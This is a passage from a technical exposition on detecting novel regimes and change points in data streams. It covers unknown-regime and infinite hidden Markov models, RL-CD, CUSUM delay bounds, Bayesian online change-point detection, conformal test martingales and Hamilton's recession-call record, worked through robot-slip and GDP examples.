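For the GDP model, let the unknown regime have a normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation 20, and let the economy enter it from either known regime with probability 0.001 per quarter. The following results again start from a predicted recession probability of 0.088:

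| Growth | Surprise in the two-regime model | Recession, two regimes | Recession, with "unknown" added | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | 3.45 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.0006 |
| −8% | 6.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.012 |
| −13% | 11.0 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| −20% | 21.3 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |
| −32.9% | 52.9 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

The model immediately assigns the pandemic quarter to the "unknown" regime. The quarter's density is 0.0052 under that regime and about 10⁻²² under recession, so any reasonable probability of entering the unknown regime would give the same result.

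The model classifies a single reading of −8% as recession. The reading's density is 0.0184 under the unknown regime and 0.0159 under recession, so it only slightly favours the unknown regime, and the low probability of entering that regime outweighs this evidence. This is sensible for one reading, because under the model about one recession quarter in 47 is as bad as −8%. Roughly one of the 50 or so postwar recession quarters should therefore have been that bad without any new regime.

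If growth stays at −8%, the answer becomes harder to defend. Suppose that the unknown regime continues each quarter with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to expansion or recession with equal probability. The probability of the unknown regime then passes one half only in the twelfth consecutive quarter of −8% growth, when the economy has already shrunk by more than a fifth. This takes so long because the regime's wide density has to cover everything from a collapse to a boom, so it gives little probability to any particular reading, even after a dozen identical ones.

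Tuning helps only a little. Raising the entry probability tenfold, to 0.01, moves the threshold for classifying a single reading as "unknown" from about −13% to about −10.7%. A narrower density would detect milder regimes sooner, but it would also shift probability from recession to "unknown" in ordinary bad quarters and miss extreme readings in the opposite direction.

For a single reading, the unknown regime works much like a threshold on surprise. If u is the regime's entry probability, g(y) its density and f(y) the combined predictive density of the known regimes, the unknown regime's probability exceeds one half when f(y) is less than u × g(y) / (1 − u). Since g changes slowly, the threshold in the example is a surprise of about 11. The extra regime adds persistence, because its probability carries over from one reading to the next, and it gives operators a result they can read as a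 probability. That probability still depends on the entry probability and the width, neither of which can be estimated from the reference data.

### Regimes that never return

In 1998 the econometrician Siddhartha Chib proposed a model in which every change leads to something new. Hamilton describes it as follows. The process starts in regime 1 with parameters θ₁. At each step it stays there with probability p₁₁, and otherwise moves to regime 2, whose parameters θ₂ might come from a normal distribution centred on θ₁. From regime 2 it can only stay or move on to regime 3, and so on. For three regimes, the transition probabilities are:

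| Regime now | 1 next | 2 next | 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁₁ | 1 − p₁₁ | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | p₂₂ | 1 − p₂₂ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Apart from the zeros in its transition matrix, this is an ordinary Markov-switching model, so the same filter and smoother can date the changes. New conditions are no longer a problem for the model, because it treats every change as a move to a new regime.

The bottom row is a problem for a monitor because it keeps the process in the last regime for ever, so the model describes past breaks but does not allow for another. Hamilton remarks that it is unclear how to forecast with the model. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann addressed this in 2006 by treating the breaks as draws from a common distribution, so that the size and spacing of earlier breaks inform the forecast of later ones.

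The ban on returning to earlier regimes is a worse fit for a robot. In the earlier example, the floor changed about once in 100 steps, so a walk of 10,000 steps would contain about 100 "new" regimes on only two kinds of floor. The model would also estimate each stretch of dry floor from that stretch alone, although the robot has already walked thousands of steps on dry floor. *Modelling Regime Switching and Structural Breaks with an Infinite Dimension Markov Switching Model* (Song, 2011) makes this objection for economic data, where readings are scarce. The restriction may be unnecessary even where breaks are permanent. Song and Woźniak cite evidence that a model with unrestricted transitions can capture similar patterns without fitting or forecasting any worse.

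### Models with an unlimited number of regimes

A monitor needs a model in which old regimes can return and new ones can appear. Beal, Ghahramani and Rasmussen proposed such a model, the infinite hidden Markov model, in 2002, and Teh and colleagues gave it its present form in 2006. It has infinitely many possible regimes, but only a few of them occur in any finite record.

The idea rests on a rule for assigning readings to groups, called the Dirichlet process. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A Sticky HDP-HMM with Application to Speaker Diarization*, state it in this form. After N readings, of which n_k belong to group k, the next reading belongs

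- to existing group k with probability n_k / (N + γ);
- to a new group with probability γ / (N + γ).

γ controls how readily the model opens new groups. If 150 steps belong to dry floor and 50 to wet floor, and γ is 1, the next step belongs to dry floor with probability 0.746, to wet floor with probability 0.249 and to a new kind of floor with probability 0.005. These are the probabilities before the reading arrives. The densities then reweight them, as in the ordinary filter.

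This rule ignores the order of the readings. Teh and colleagues turned it into a hidden Markov model by giving each regime its own distribution over next regimes and tying these distributions together through a shared list of regimes. Without the shared list, the model would always treat a new floor reached from dry floor and the same new floor reached from wet floor as two different regimes.

#### Making regimes last

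A serious defect of this basic version is that it doesn't favour staying in a regime over moving to another. Fox and colleagues found that it tends to split one real condition into several redundant regimes and switch rapidly among them. Once this spurious switching begins, the rule reinforces it by making frequent transitions more probable. In their test on artificial data, the model assigned different values of the reading to separate regimes even though the underlying condition was steady.

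Their "sticky" version adds a bonus κ to the probability of staying. If β_k is the share of regime k in the common list and α is the weight of that list, the expected probability of moving from regime j to regime k is

(αβ_k + κ) / (α + κ) if k = j, and αβ_k / (α + κ) otherwise.

Suppose the shares are 0.6 for dry floor, 0.3 for wet floor and 0.1 for all unseen floors together, with α = 1. Without the bonus (κ = 0), a robot on dry floor has expected probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for its next step. With κ = 9, they become 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. A single odd reading is then less likely to open a new regime, though the probability of an unseen floor is still above zero. Fox and colleagues estimate κ from the data together with the rest of the model.

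The model was developed to work out who spoke when in recorded meetings without being told the number of speakers, and it was tested on 21 meetings from a standard benchmark. The problem resembles the monitor's because familiar voices return and a new person may speak at any time. The basic version performed worse than the best existing systems, but the sticky version matched them.

#### Learning what the new regime is like

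The main advantage of an infinite model over a fixed "unknown" regime is that it learns a new regime's parameters. The new regime's density starts wide, because those parameters could be almost anything, and narrows around the readings as they arrive.

In the GDP example, the new regime can instead have an unknown mean, with the same variance around it as the known regimes. The entry probability stays at 0.001 and the staying probability at 0.9. The initial uncertainty about the mean is set so that the new regime's density for the first reading is the same as before, with a standard deviation of 20. After one quarter of −8%, its density for the next quarter is centred near −7.8%, with a standard deviation of only 4.5. The probability of a new regime is 0.012 after the first quarter, as before, then rises to 0.09, 0.44 and 0.87 over the next three. It passes one half in the fourth quarter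 instead of the twelfth.

In Fox and colleagues' version, the parameters of a new regime come from a distribution that the analyst chooses in advance. Song refined this by having the model learn the distribution from earlier regimes. If the mean slip was 1 cm on the first floor and 2 cm on the second, a mean of 3 cm on a third floor becomes more plausible than 30 cm. This speeds up recognition when new regimes resemble the old ones in scale, but hinders it somewhat when they do not.

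Song used the model to test whether American real interest rates after 1981 behaved in a new way or returned to an earlier pattern, a question economists had been unable to settle. The model placed the turning points at the beginning of 1973 and in the middle of 1981, and a model with returning regimes predicted the rates better than one with permanent breaks. Inflation showed both returning regimes and permanent breaks. The work was revised and published as *Modelling Regime Switching and Structural Breaks with an Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Song, 2014). Song and Woźniak give the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 as an example of a regime that a finite model could not represent. The crisis had a different source from any earlier fall in share prices, so a model with "bull" and "bear" regimes fitted to past markets had no regime that matched it.

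#### False novelty

A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the most probable regime is one that was absent from the reference data. However, Song and Woźniak warn that these models can produce an extra regime that mimics an existing one, and advise against using them to count regimes. The duplicate hardly affects forecasts, since two copies of "wet floor" give the same prediction as one, but it can cause the monitor to raise a false alarm.

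Stickiness reduces this problem but can also cause it. Fox and colleagues found that, with a strong bonus for staying, their simpler fitting procedure sometimes gave two stretches of the same condition different labels, which were then hard to merge. A robot that returned to dry floor after an hour on carpet could set off a false alarm for a new floor. They largely solved this by revising all the labels in the record together instead of one at a time.

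The distribution the model assumes for the readings also matters. A speaker's voice does not follow a single normal distribution, so a model that assumes it does may need several regimes to describe one person. Fox and colleagues got their best results only after they let each regime use a mixture of normal distributions.

Computation is another obstacle, because the fitting procedure goes over the whole record many times. Some of Fox and colleagues' comparisons used 30,000 passes, which is acceptable for examining a recording but not for a robot that needs an answer before its next step. Analysts often cap the number of regimes well above the number they expect. Song and Woźniak report that an ordinary model with many regimes then performs about as well as a model with no cap, as long as some regimes stay empty. The empty regimes are available for new conditions, but once they are all in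 use, the model cannot add more.

*Reinforcement Learning In Presence Of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* applies the sticky model to agents, using it to infer which of several conditions, or contexts, governs an agent's environment. It adds a step called context distillation, which identifies and removes spurious contexts. The need for this step suggests that false novelty is as much of a problem for agents as for recordings of meetings.

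### Agents that build new models of their environment

A similar but more direct method comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) introduced RL-CD, which keeps several partial models of the environment and creates another when none of them predicts well.

Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, describes the steps:

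1. Each model estimates the probabilities of the next state and the reward for every state and action, using the agent's experience while that model was in use.
2. At every step, the method computes an error score for each model from its recent predictions.
3. The model with the lowest score becomes the active one, and the agent acts on it.
4. If every score is above a fixed threshold, the method starts a new, empty model and makes that one active.

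Suppose that the robot brakes from walking speed. Its dry-floor model predicts that it will stop within 10 cm and its wet-floor model within 20 cm, but it slides 60 cm. The errors are 50 cm for the dry-floor model and 40 cm for the wet-floor model. A regime filter with only these two models would classify the floor as wet, because that model's error is smaller. RL-CD also compares each error with a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 15 cm, it would reject both models and start a third.

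Each model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, so a familiar action with an unfamiliar result counts as an error even if the agent often visits the resulting state.

Da Silva and colleagues tested RL-CD in a simple changing environment and a noisy one. It did better than two standard learning algorithms, and it had advantages over methods designed for changing environments. It outperformed the standard algorithms because it stores each model and can reuse it when an old condition returns. Q-learning, the best-known of the standard algorithms, keeps one set of estimates and overwrites it when conditions change, so it must relearn an old condition each time that condition returns.

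Padakandla calls the method highly memory-intensive because it stores complete estimates of transitions and rewards for every context it has detected. Its threshold has the same weakness as a threshold on surprise. If it is too low, noise produces superfluous models, and if it is too high, the agent keeps using its wet-floor model on ice. Later methods in Padakandla's survey detect changes better, one of them by using a CUSUM for each model. But two of them, a two-threshold switching rule and a variant of Q-learning called Context QL, assume that the designers know the pattern of changes in advance, so they are better at telling known contexts apart but can't handle an unforeseen one.

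When RL-CD creates a new model, it starts learning from the new conditions, but an agent that keeps learning on ice may fall many times before that model is any good. A monitor attached to a fixed policy could instead use RL-CD's test for creating a model to decide when to stop the robot.

### New regimes that produce familiar readings

All these remedies work only if the new regime produces readings that differ from those of the known regimes. Suppose the robot walks onto polished stone, where its short, careful steps slip by 2 cm on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, exactly as on wet floor. The stone may still be more dangerous, for example because the robot needs twice the distance to stop. But each slip reading has the same density as on wet floor, so the average surprise is still 0.73 and the unknown regime gains no probability. The readings give an infinite model no evidence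 for a new group, since wet floor already explains them fully, and a prediction model that receives only slip readings makes no unusual errors.

No calculation on the readings can distinguish a new regime from a known one if both give every possible sequence of readings the same probability. An alarm rule depends only on the readings up to the present step, so every possible sequence of alarms also has the same probability in both regimes. Suppose polished stone is new to the monitor but gives sequences of readings the same probabilities as wet floor does. If the monitor raises a false alarm once in 10,000 steps on wet floor, it will raise alarms at the same rate on polished stone, also by chance.

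The condition applies to whole sequences, so a new regime can sometimes be recognised even when each reading is ordinary. Suppose the left foot slips 1.5 cm and the right foot 2.5 cm in strict alternation. Each reading would be normal for wet floor, and only a model in which a reading may depend on the one before could recognise the new floor from their order. Similarly, a hundred identical readings of 2 cm from the jammed sensor are unusual together, although each is ordinary. An infinite model that estimates a separate variance for each regime could recognise the jam.

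If the sequences match completely, the engineers need another signal, such as the stopping distance on polished stone. The 2020 recession would have posed the same problem if GDP had fallen at a rate of only 2%. A model of GDP growth could not then have distinguished the quarter from an ordinary recession, but the spending figures could still have shown households cutting back on services instead of durable goods.

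## How quickly can a change be detected, and at what cost in false alarms?

To stop the robot on ice, an operator needs to know only that the floor has changed, not what it has changed into. Statisticians call a detector built for this task a change-point detector. For a given rate of false alarms, there is a theoretical limit on how quickly any such detector can detect a change.

### CUSUM from the likelihood ratio

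Suppose that the readings are independent. They have density f₀ until an unknown change point and density f₁ afterwards. Give each reading x the score

ℓ(x) = ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)],

which is positive when the reading fits the new density better than the old one. In the earlier example, slip has a mean of 2 cm on wet floor and 3 cm on ice, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm on both, so ℓ(x) = 4(x − 2.5).

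If the change came just before reading k, the readings before k have the same density as they would without any change. The log-likelihood ratio of "changed at k" to "never changed" is therefore the sum of the scores from reading k to the latest reading n. Since k is unknown, CUSUM uses whichever k makes this sum largest. It doesn't have to search for that k, because a simple recursion gives the same total:

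Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), starting from W₀ = 0.

The reset to zero works because a stretch of readings with a negative total can only weaken the case for a change, so the best candidate for k lies after it. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b. With b = 7.6, the robot's monitor gives a false alarm about once in 10,000 steps on wet floor. Here it is on six steps, the last four of them on ice:

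| Slip | Floor | Score | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 cm | Wet | −1.6 | 0 |
| 1.6 cm | Wet | −3.6 | 0 |
| 3.2 cm | Ice | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.7 cm | Ice | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 3.4 cm | Ice | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 2.9 cm | Ice | 1.6 | 8.8 (alarm) |

A monitor that tested each reading separately would need a threshold of 3.86 cm to have the same false alarm rate, and none of these readings comes near it. On average, that monitor would take 23 steps on ice to raise an alarm, while CUSUM takes between four and five.

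### The limit on delay

The average score of a reading after the change has a name, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀:

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)] dx.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between two densities is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the average score before the change is −D(f₀‖f₁), so the running total keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the total climbs by D(f₁‖f₀) per reading on average.

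In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden asked how short the delay could be in the worst case, meaning the worst possible change point and the most misleading readings before it. Let γ be the mean time to false alarm that the operator insists on. Lorden proved that, for large γ, the smallest achievable worst-case delay is about

ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

and that CUSUM achieves it. This was the first optimality result for the worst-case problem, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work. In 1986 George Moustakides strengthened it. As Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, recount, he showed that no detector has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM at any γ, large or small.

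Ordinary readings seldom build up much evidence for a change by chance, and raising the threshold by one unit makes false alarms about e times rarer. A threshold of ln γ is therefore enough to keep false alarms γ readings apart on average. After a change, the accumulated evidence takes about ln γ / D readings to reach that threshold.

For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, the divergence is δ²/2. Allowing one false alarm per 10,000 readings gives ln γ = 9.21 and the following delays:

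| Shift of the mean | Divergence | Lorden's formula | CUSUM, threshold set exactly | Judging each reading separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 18 readings | 15 readings | 305 readings |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 readings | 49 readings | 1,550 readings |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 295 readings | 153 readings | 3,800 readings |

The fourth column comes from a more accurate approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. Its values are lower than those in the third because Lorden's formula becomes exact only as γ grows without limit, and 10,000 is not large enough when the shift is small. A threshold of ln γ meets the false-alarm limit but is higher than necessary here. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, it would produce a false alarm only once in more than 400,000 readings, when the operator's limit was one in 10,000, and it would take longer to detect the change.

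In Lorden's formula, halving the shift roughly quadruples the detection delay, but a large cut in false alarms adds relatively little. Going from one false alarm in 10,000 readings to one in 100 million only doubles the delay.

A single run can give a misleading picture of detection delay and false alarm rates. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see in a plot of the readings. Their run has a delay of 60 readings with a threshold of 2, and a false alarm at reading 112 with a threshold of 1. Siegmund's approximation for the threshold of 2 gives a false alarm about every 1,000 readings and an average delay of about 250 when the statistic starts at zero, so the delay in their run was much shorter than average by chance.

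Lorden's criterion is pessimistic because it assumes that the readings before the change were as unhelpful as possible. Moshe Pollak's milder criterion averages over those readings and takes only the worst change point, but it leads to the same first-order formula. Tartakovsky and colleagues add that no single detector can have the shortest delay for every possible change point, which is why researchers use a worst case or an average.

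### When readings depend on one another

The robot's successive slip readings are not independent, so each density is replaced with the conditional density of the reading given all earlier readings. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai proved that CUSUM with scores based on these conditional densities still achieves the best worst-case delay for large γ, provided that the average score after the change converges to a positive number I. The delay is then about ln γ / I.

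A hidden Markov model suits this scheme because its filter already computes the density of each reading given the past. Each reading's score is its surprise under the reference model minus its surprise under a model of the changed conditions. A crossing between dry and wet floor raises the surprise under the reference model only briefly, so the monitor can tolerate it. *Asymptotic operating characteristics of an optimal change point detection* notes that Cheng-Der Fuh proved in 2003 that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal for hidden Markov models too. CUSUM's recursion generally fails when readings depend on the past, so the detector has to compare many candidate change points at every step. In practice, it considers only those in a recent window.

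Dependence between readings also slows detection. Suppose that each slip reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and that the correlation fades geometrically as readings get further apart. Because successive readings partly repeat one another, each adds only a third as much evidence of a shift in the mean as an independent reading would. For a shift of one standard deviation, the delay from Lorden's formula rises from 18 readings to 55.

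Ignoring the dependence is worse. An engineer who set the threshold for one false alarm in 10,000 as if these correlated readings were independent would get one in roughly 100. The correlation makes long runs of high readings common even when nothing has changed, and each run pushes the CUSUM statistic toward the threshold. Engineers can catch this error before deployment by counting the alarms the detector raises on reference data they did not use for fitting.

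### When the new distribution is unknown

CUSUM needs f₁, and an engineer who has never recorded the robot on ice does not have it. One option is to guess the size of the shift. The table shows the average delay when the guess is wrong, again with one false alarm in 10,000 readings:

| Actual shift | CUSUM designed for 1 standard deviation | CUSUM designed for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15 readings | 18 readings |
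| 0.5 | 73 readings | 49 readings |
| 0.25 | 524 readings | 204 readings |

Designing CUSUM for too small a shift adds little delay, but designing it for too large a shift can delay detection severely. If the actual shift is less than half the designed size, the average score stays negative even after the change, so the alarm sounds only after a chance run of high scores. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) defines a class of possible new distributions and runs CUSUM against the one that is hardest to detect, which here is the smallest shift that matters. This takes longer to detect a change than a CUSUM built for the true distribution, but by no more than a known factor when false alarms are rare.

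Another option is to use a method that doesn't require choosing a single f₁ in advance. The generalised likelihood ratio method takes the best-fitting f₁ for every candidate change point, and the mixture method averages over many possible f₁ with weights fixed in advance. Lai showed that the mixture method reaches the first-order limit on delay whichever f₁ is true. Not knowing f₁ still lengthens the delay by an amount that the first-order formula leaves out, and both methods need more computation because neither has a simple recursion in general.

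The simplest option is to accumulate surprise, which doesn't require f₁. In *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, Cooper and Meyn (2024) study running totals whose scores need not be likelihood ratios. The score must only be negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. The average surprise is 0.73 on wet floor and 2.73 on ice, so surprise minus 1.73 meets this condition. By their first-order formula, this total takes about 10 readings to detect ice at one false alarm in 10,000, against 5 for a CUSUM that uses the true density of ice. Twice the delay is a moderate drawback for a monitor that needs only the reference data. The drawback is larger for small shifts of the mean, which barely raise the average surprise.

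### Bayesian online change-point detection

The Bayesian approach starts from a probability that the change will come at the next reading. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev took this probability to be constant and showed that the best rule is to raise an alarm once the probability that the change has already happened passes a threshold. That second probability can be computed with a two-regime Hamilton filter in which the second regime is permanent. *Exactly Optimal Bayesian Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (Ford, James and Molloy, 2020) proved that the same rule is exactly optimal when the readings come from a hidden Markov model, and not only for large γ.

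Shiryaev's rule covers one change to a known distribution. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, allow any number of changes to unknown ones. Their method tracks the *run length*, the number of readings since the last change. The *hazard rate* is the probability that a run ends at the next step, and it is constant at 1/λ if runs last λ readings on average and the chance of ending does not depend on age. For each new reading, the algorithm does the following:

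1. For every possible run length, compute the density of the new reading given only the readings in that run.
2. Multiply it by the current probability of that run length.
3. Give a share 1 − 1/λ of each product to the run that is one reading longer, and pool the remaining shares in a run of length zero.
4. Divide everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.
5. Update each run's estimate of its own parameters with the new reading.

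Suppose the robot has been on wet floor so long that its mean slip there is known to be 2 cm. The hazard rate is 0.01, and the mean slip on any new floor is assumed, before any readings, to be 2 cm give or take 1 cm. The robot then takes five steps on ice, slipping 3 cm each time. The probability that the current run started with one of these steps is 0.02 after the first step, then 0.12, 0.46, 0.85 and 0.97. The method needs no description of ice in advance, and its estimate of the new mean is already 2.8 cm after the first step.

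A usable alarm has to sum the probabilities of all short run lengths. The probability that the run length is exactly zero can't signal a change by itself, because with a constant hazard rate, step 3 sets it to 0.01 after every reading, however strange.

Adams and MacKay assume that readings within a run are independent, that each run's parameters are drawn independently of earlier runs, and that the designer knows the hazard rate. The run-length probabilities are exactly right if all these assumptions hold. If any of them fails, the method does not guarantee a limit on how often false alarms occur. Like Chib's model, it treats a return to dry floor as something new, so on its own it would raise an alarm at every familiar crossing.

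"Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection" gives demonstrations that are suggestive more than conclusive. One uses daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from July 1972 to June 1975, with an expected gap between changes of λ = 250 trading days. It plots the run-length probabilities beside the start of the OPEC oil embargo, the resignation of President Nixon and the conviction of two of the Watergate conspirators. The paper reports neither a detection delay nor a count of false alarms, and those three years were so eventful that a change detected on almost any date would have been near some event. The computation per reading grows with the length of the record, but discarding very improbable run lengths keeps it roughly constant.

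### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale gives a guarantee on false alarms without any model of the readings' distribution. It works like a gambler who bets that conditions have changed:

1. Give each new reading a strangeness score, for instance the gap between predicted and actual slip.
2. Compute its p-value, the fraction of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as high. Ties are broken at random.
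3. Multiply the gambler's stake by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones and 0 to sit out.
4. Raise an alarm when the stake has grown by a factor c.

The assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the readings is equally probable. This holds when the readings are independent and have one fixed distribution. Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the gambler cannot expect a profit. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of the stake *ever* reaching c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. A monitor that raises an alarm when the stake has grown 100-fold therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long it runs.

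That guarantee is far stronger than a mean time to false alarm, but it makes detection slower. Each reading can multiply the stake by at most 1.5, so the stake needs at least 12 readings to grow a hundredfold, even if every reading is the strangest yet. On ice, a gambler who always bet on small p-values would need about 13.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, that any change breaks exchangeability, even a harmless one. The method monitors a model that predicts a label Y from an input X. For the robot, X could be its posture and the commanded step, and Y the slip that follows. When the mix of inputs changes, for example because the robot turns more corners, the method estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and reweights the reference scores to match. An alarm then means either that the same input now leads to a different result,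 or that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to correct. A second martingale, which tracks only the inputs, helps to distinguish the two. If this martingale stays low during an alarm, the relation between input and result has probably changed, as it does when the robot walks on ice.

In a test on American medical-spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable. On average, the standard martingale raised a needless alarm and the reweighted one did not. They also tested rival methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which track how often the prediction intervals miss. When they instead changed the relation between inputs and labels, the average delays, in readings, were as follows:

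| Data | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm | Rival, same guarantee | WATCH, mean time to false alarm of 20,000 | Rival, same guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The advantage is large under the stricter guarantee. Under the looser guarantee, which WATCH meets by restarting its bets in a scheme related to CUSUM, the advantage shrinks, and it disappears on the bicycle data. However, the competing method needs far more computation as the record grows. None of these models acts on its surroundings, and all of them receive the true label right after each prediction.

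The guarantee assumes that, given the collection of past readings, their order gives no further information about the next one. The first four versions of the paper left this condition out of the main theorem. Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with only three observations, and it holds in the setting of their experiments. It does not hold for a robot that crosses between dry and wet floors, because the most recent readings reveal which floor it is on. The guarantee would therefore not hold for raw slip readings, even in familiar conditions. Engineers could instead feed the martingale the probability that the regime filter gave to a slip at least as large as the one observed. Those values are independent and uniform if the regime model is right, but the guarantee then depends on that model.

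### The recession record

The regime-switching models that economists use to call recessions have one of the longest public records of any detector. Hamilton declares a recession when the Econbrowser index rises above 67% and declares it over when the index falls below 33%. The index lags one quarter behind the latest GDP figure.

The table compares these calls with the dates set by the committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research. The last column counts the quarters after the economy's peak quarter for which GDP figures had come out.

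| Official peak | Committee's announcement | Call by Hamilton's rule | Months from peak to call | Readings from peak to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | none | May 1970 | 5 | 1 |
| November 1973 | none | May 1974 | 6 | 1 |
| January 1980 | June 1980 | November 1979 | 2 before | 2 before |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | February 1982 | 7 | 1 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | February 1991 | 7 | 1 |
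| March 2001 | November 2001 | February 2002 | 11 | 3 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 30 January 2009 | 13 | 4 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 30 July 2020 | 5 | 2 |

These delays look long in months. The 2001 recession ended in November, three months before the call, and the brief 2020 recession was also over by the time Hamilton announced it. But the seven late calls took only 1.9 readings on average, and most of the delay was spent waiting for statisticians to publish the next figure. A robot that produces a reading every second would have four readings in four seconds.

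Theory predicts delays about this long. With the published parameters, the divergence between recession and expansion is 5.397² / (2 × 10.18) = 1.43. For one false alarm in 200 quarters, roughly the length of the record, Lorden's formula gives a delay of 3.7 readings. The observed delays are somewhat shorter, but eight recessions are too few for a finer test, and growth often weakens before the official peak.

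Every recession call up to January 2021 came during a recession or was followed by one. The call of November 1979 is doubtful because it came two months before the peak and dated the start of the recession to the second quarter of 1979. By the strict definition it is a false alarm, the only one in half a century. Most of the record was reconstructed afterwards. Hamilton has published the index only since July 2005, so only the calls for the last two recessions were made public at the time. For the earlier ones, Chauvet and Hamilton, in *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* (2006), used GDP figures as first released, but they chose the rule knowing when those recessions had occurred.

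*Calling Recessions in Real Time* (Hamilton, 2010) explains why the recession call of 2009 was slow. The figures available at the time showed growth of 0.9% and 2.8% in the first two quarters of 2008 and a slight fall in the third. The recession index stood at 46.9% in October 2008 and reached 88.4% only when the fourth quarter's fall of 3.9% was published. With the later published parameters, a typical recession quarter adds 1.43 to the log-odds of recession. The first two quarters of 2008 together subtracted 0.7, while the fourth added 2.7. The formula for the average delay is of little use for predicting the delay in a single episode when the new regime happens to begin with readings typical of the old one. In 2001 the problem was the data, which showed three straight quarters of decline only after revision.

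The rule took longer to call the ends of recessions than their beginnings. It usually called an end two or three readings after the official trough, but the recovery that began in March 1991 was so weak that the rule didn't call it until February 1993, seven readings later. The rule called beginnings anywhere from seven months before the committee's announcement to three months after it, and it called the end of the 2001 recession almost a year before the committee did.

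#### Monthly data

More frequent readings should help. In 2008 Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger compared methods for dating recessions, using monthly data on industrial production, income, sales and employment as originally released. A regime-switching model of all four series did better than a method that finds peaks and troughs in each series and then matches them up, although Hamilton reports that the simpler method also performed reasonably well. Chauvet and Piger declared a recession only when its probability stayed above 80% for three months in a row.

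This rule would have called the 2007 recession on 1 January 2009, only four weeks before the GDP rule, even though it had ten monthly readings after the peak and the GDP rule had four quarterly ones. Monthly series are noisier, so each reading carries less evidence. The three-month requirement also delayed the call, but an alarm that followed only the latest month would have switched off in the middle of the worst recession since the war. The model's probability for the latest month fell from 99.2% with September's data to 16.1% with October's.

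Other signals were faster in that recession. Jeremy Nalewaik's model, which uses gross domestic income as well as GDP, and Hamilton's own model of unemployment both gave a strong recession signal by September 2008. Hamilton still prefers GDP for an automatic rule, because the income-based signal was less reliable in some earlier recessions and the behaviour of unemployment changes over time. Attempts to predict recessions did much worse. James Stock and Mark Watson's leading index, built on indicators that had spiked before every recession in their sample, missed the 1990 recession. In August 2008, eight months into a recession, a model based on interest rates put the chance of one within a year at 10%.

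### Setting the threshold

Theory leaves the operator to choose γ, and the right choice depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Shiryaev put this into the problem itself by charging a fixed loss for a false alarm and a smaller loss for every reading after the change without an alarm. A rough version for CUSUM needs only a line of algebra. Let F be the cost of a needless stop, C the cost of each reading by which the alarm is late, and M the average number of readings between real changes. The average cost per reading is then about

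F/γ + C ln γ / (D × M),

and it is lowest when

γ = D × M × F / C.

Suppose the robot meets ice once in 100,000 steps. It has a 5% chance of falling at each step on ice, and a fall costs as much as 200 needless stops, so each late reading costs as much as 10. With D = 2, the best mean time to false alarm is 2 × 100,000 / 10 = 20,000 readings. The costs below are in needless stops per 100,000 steps:

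| Mean time to false alarm | Average delay on ice | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 readings | 3.8 readings | 50 | 38 | 88 |
| 20,000 readings | 5.0 readings | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| 200,000 readings | 6.1 readings | 0.5 | 61 | 62 |

The operator cannot learn M from reference data that contain no ice, and may be wrong about it by a factor of ten. The table suggests that an error of this size is tolerable, especially if it leads to too few false alarms. The total rises by 13% if γ is ten times too high, but by more than 60% if γ is ten times too low. This is because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, while the number of false alarms is inversely proportional to γ.

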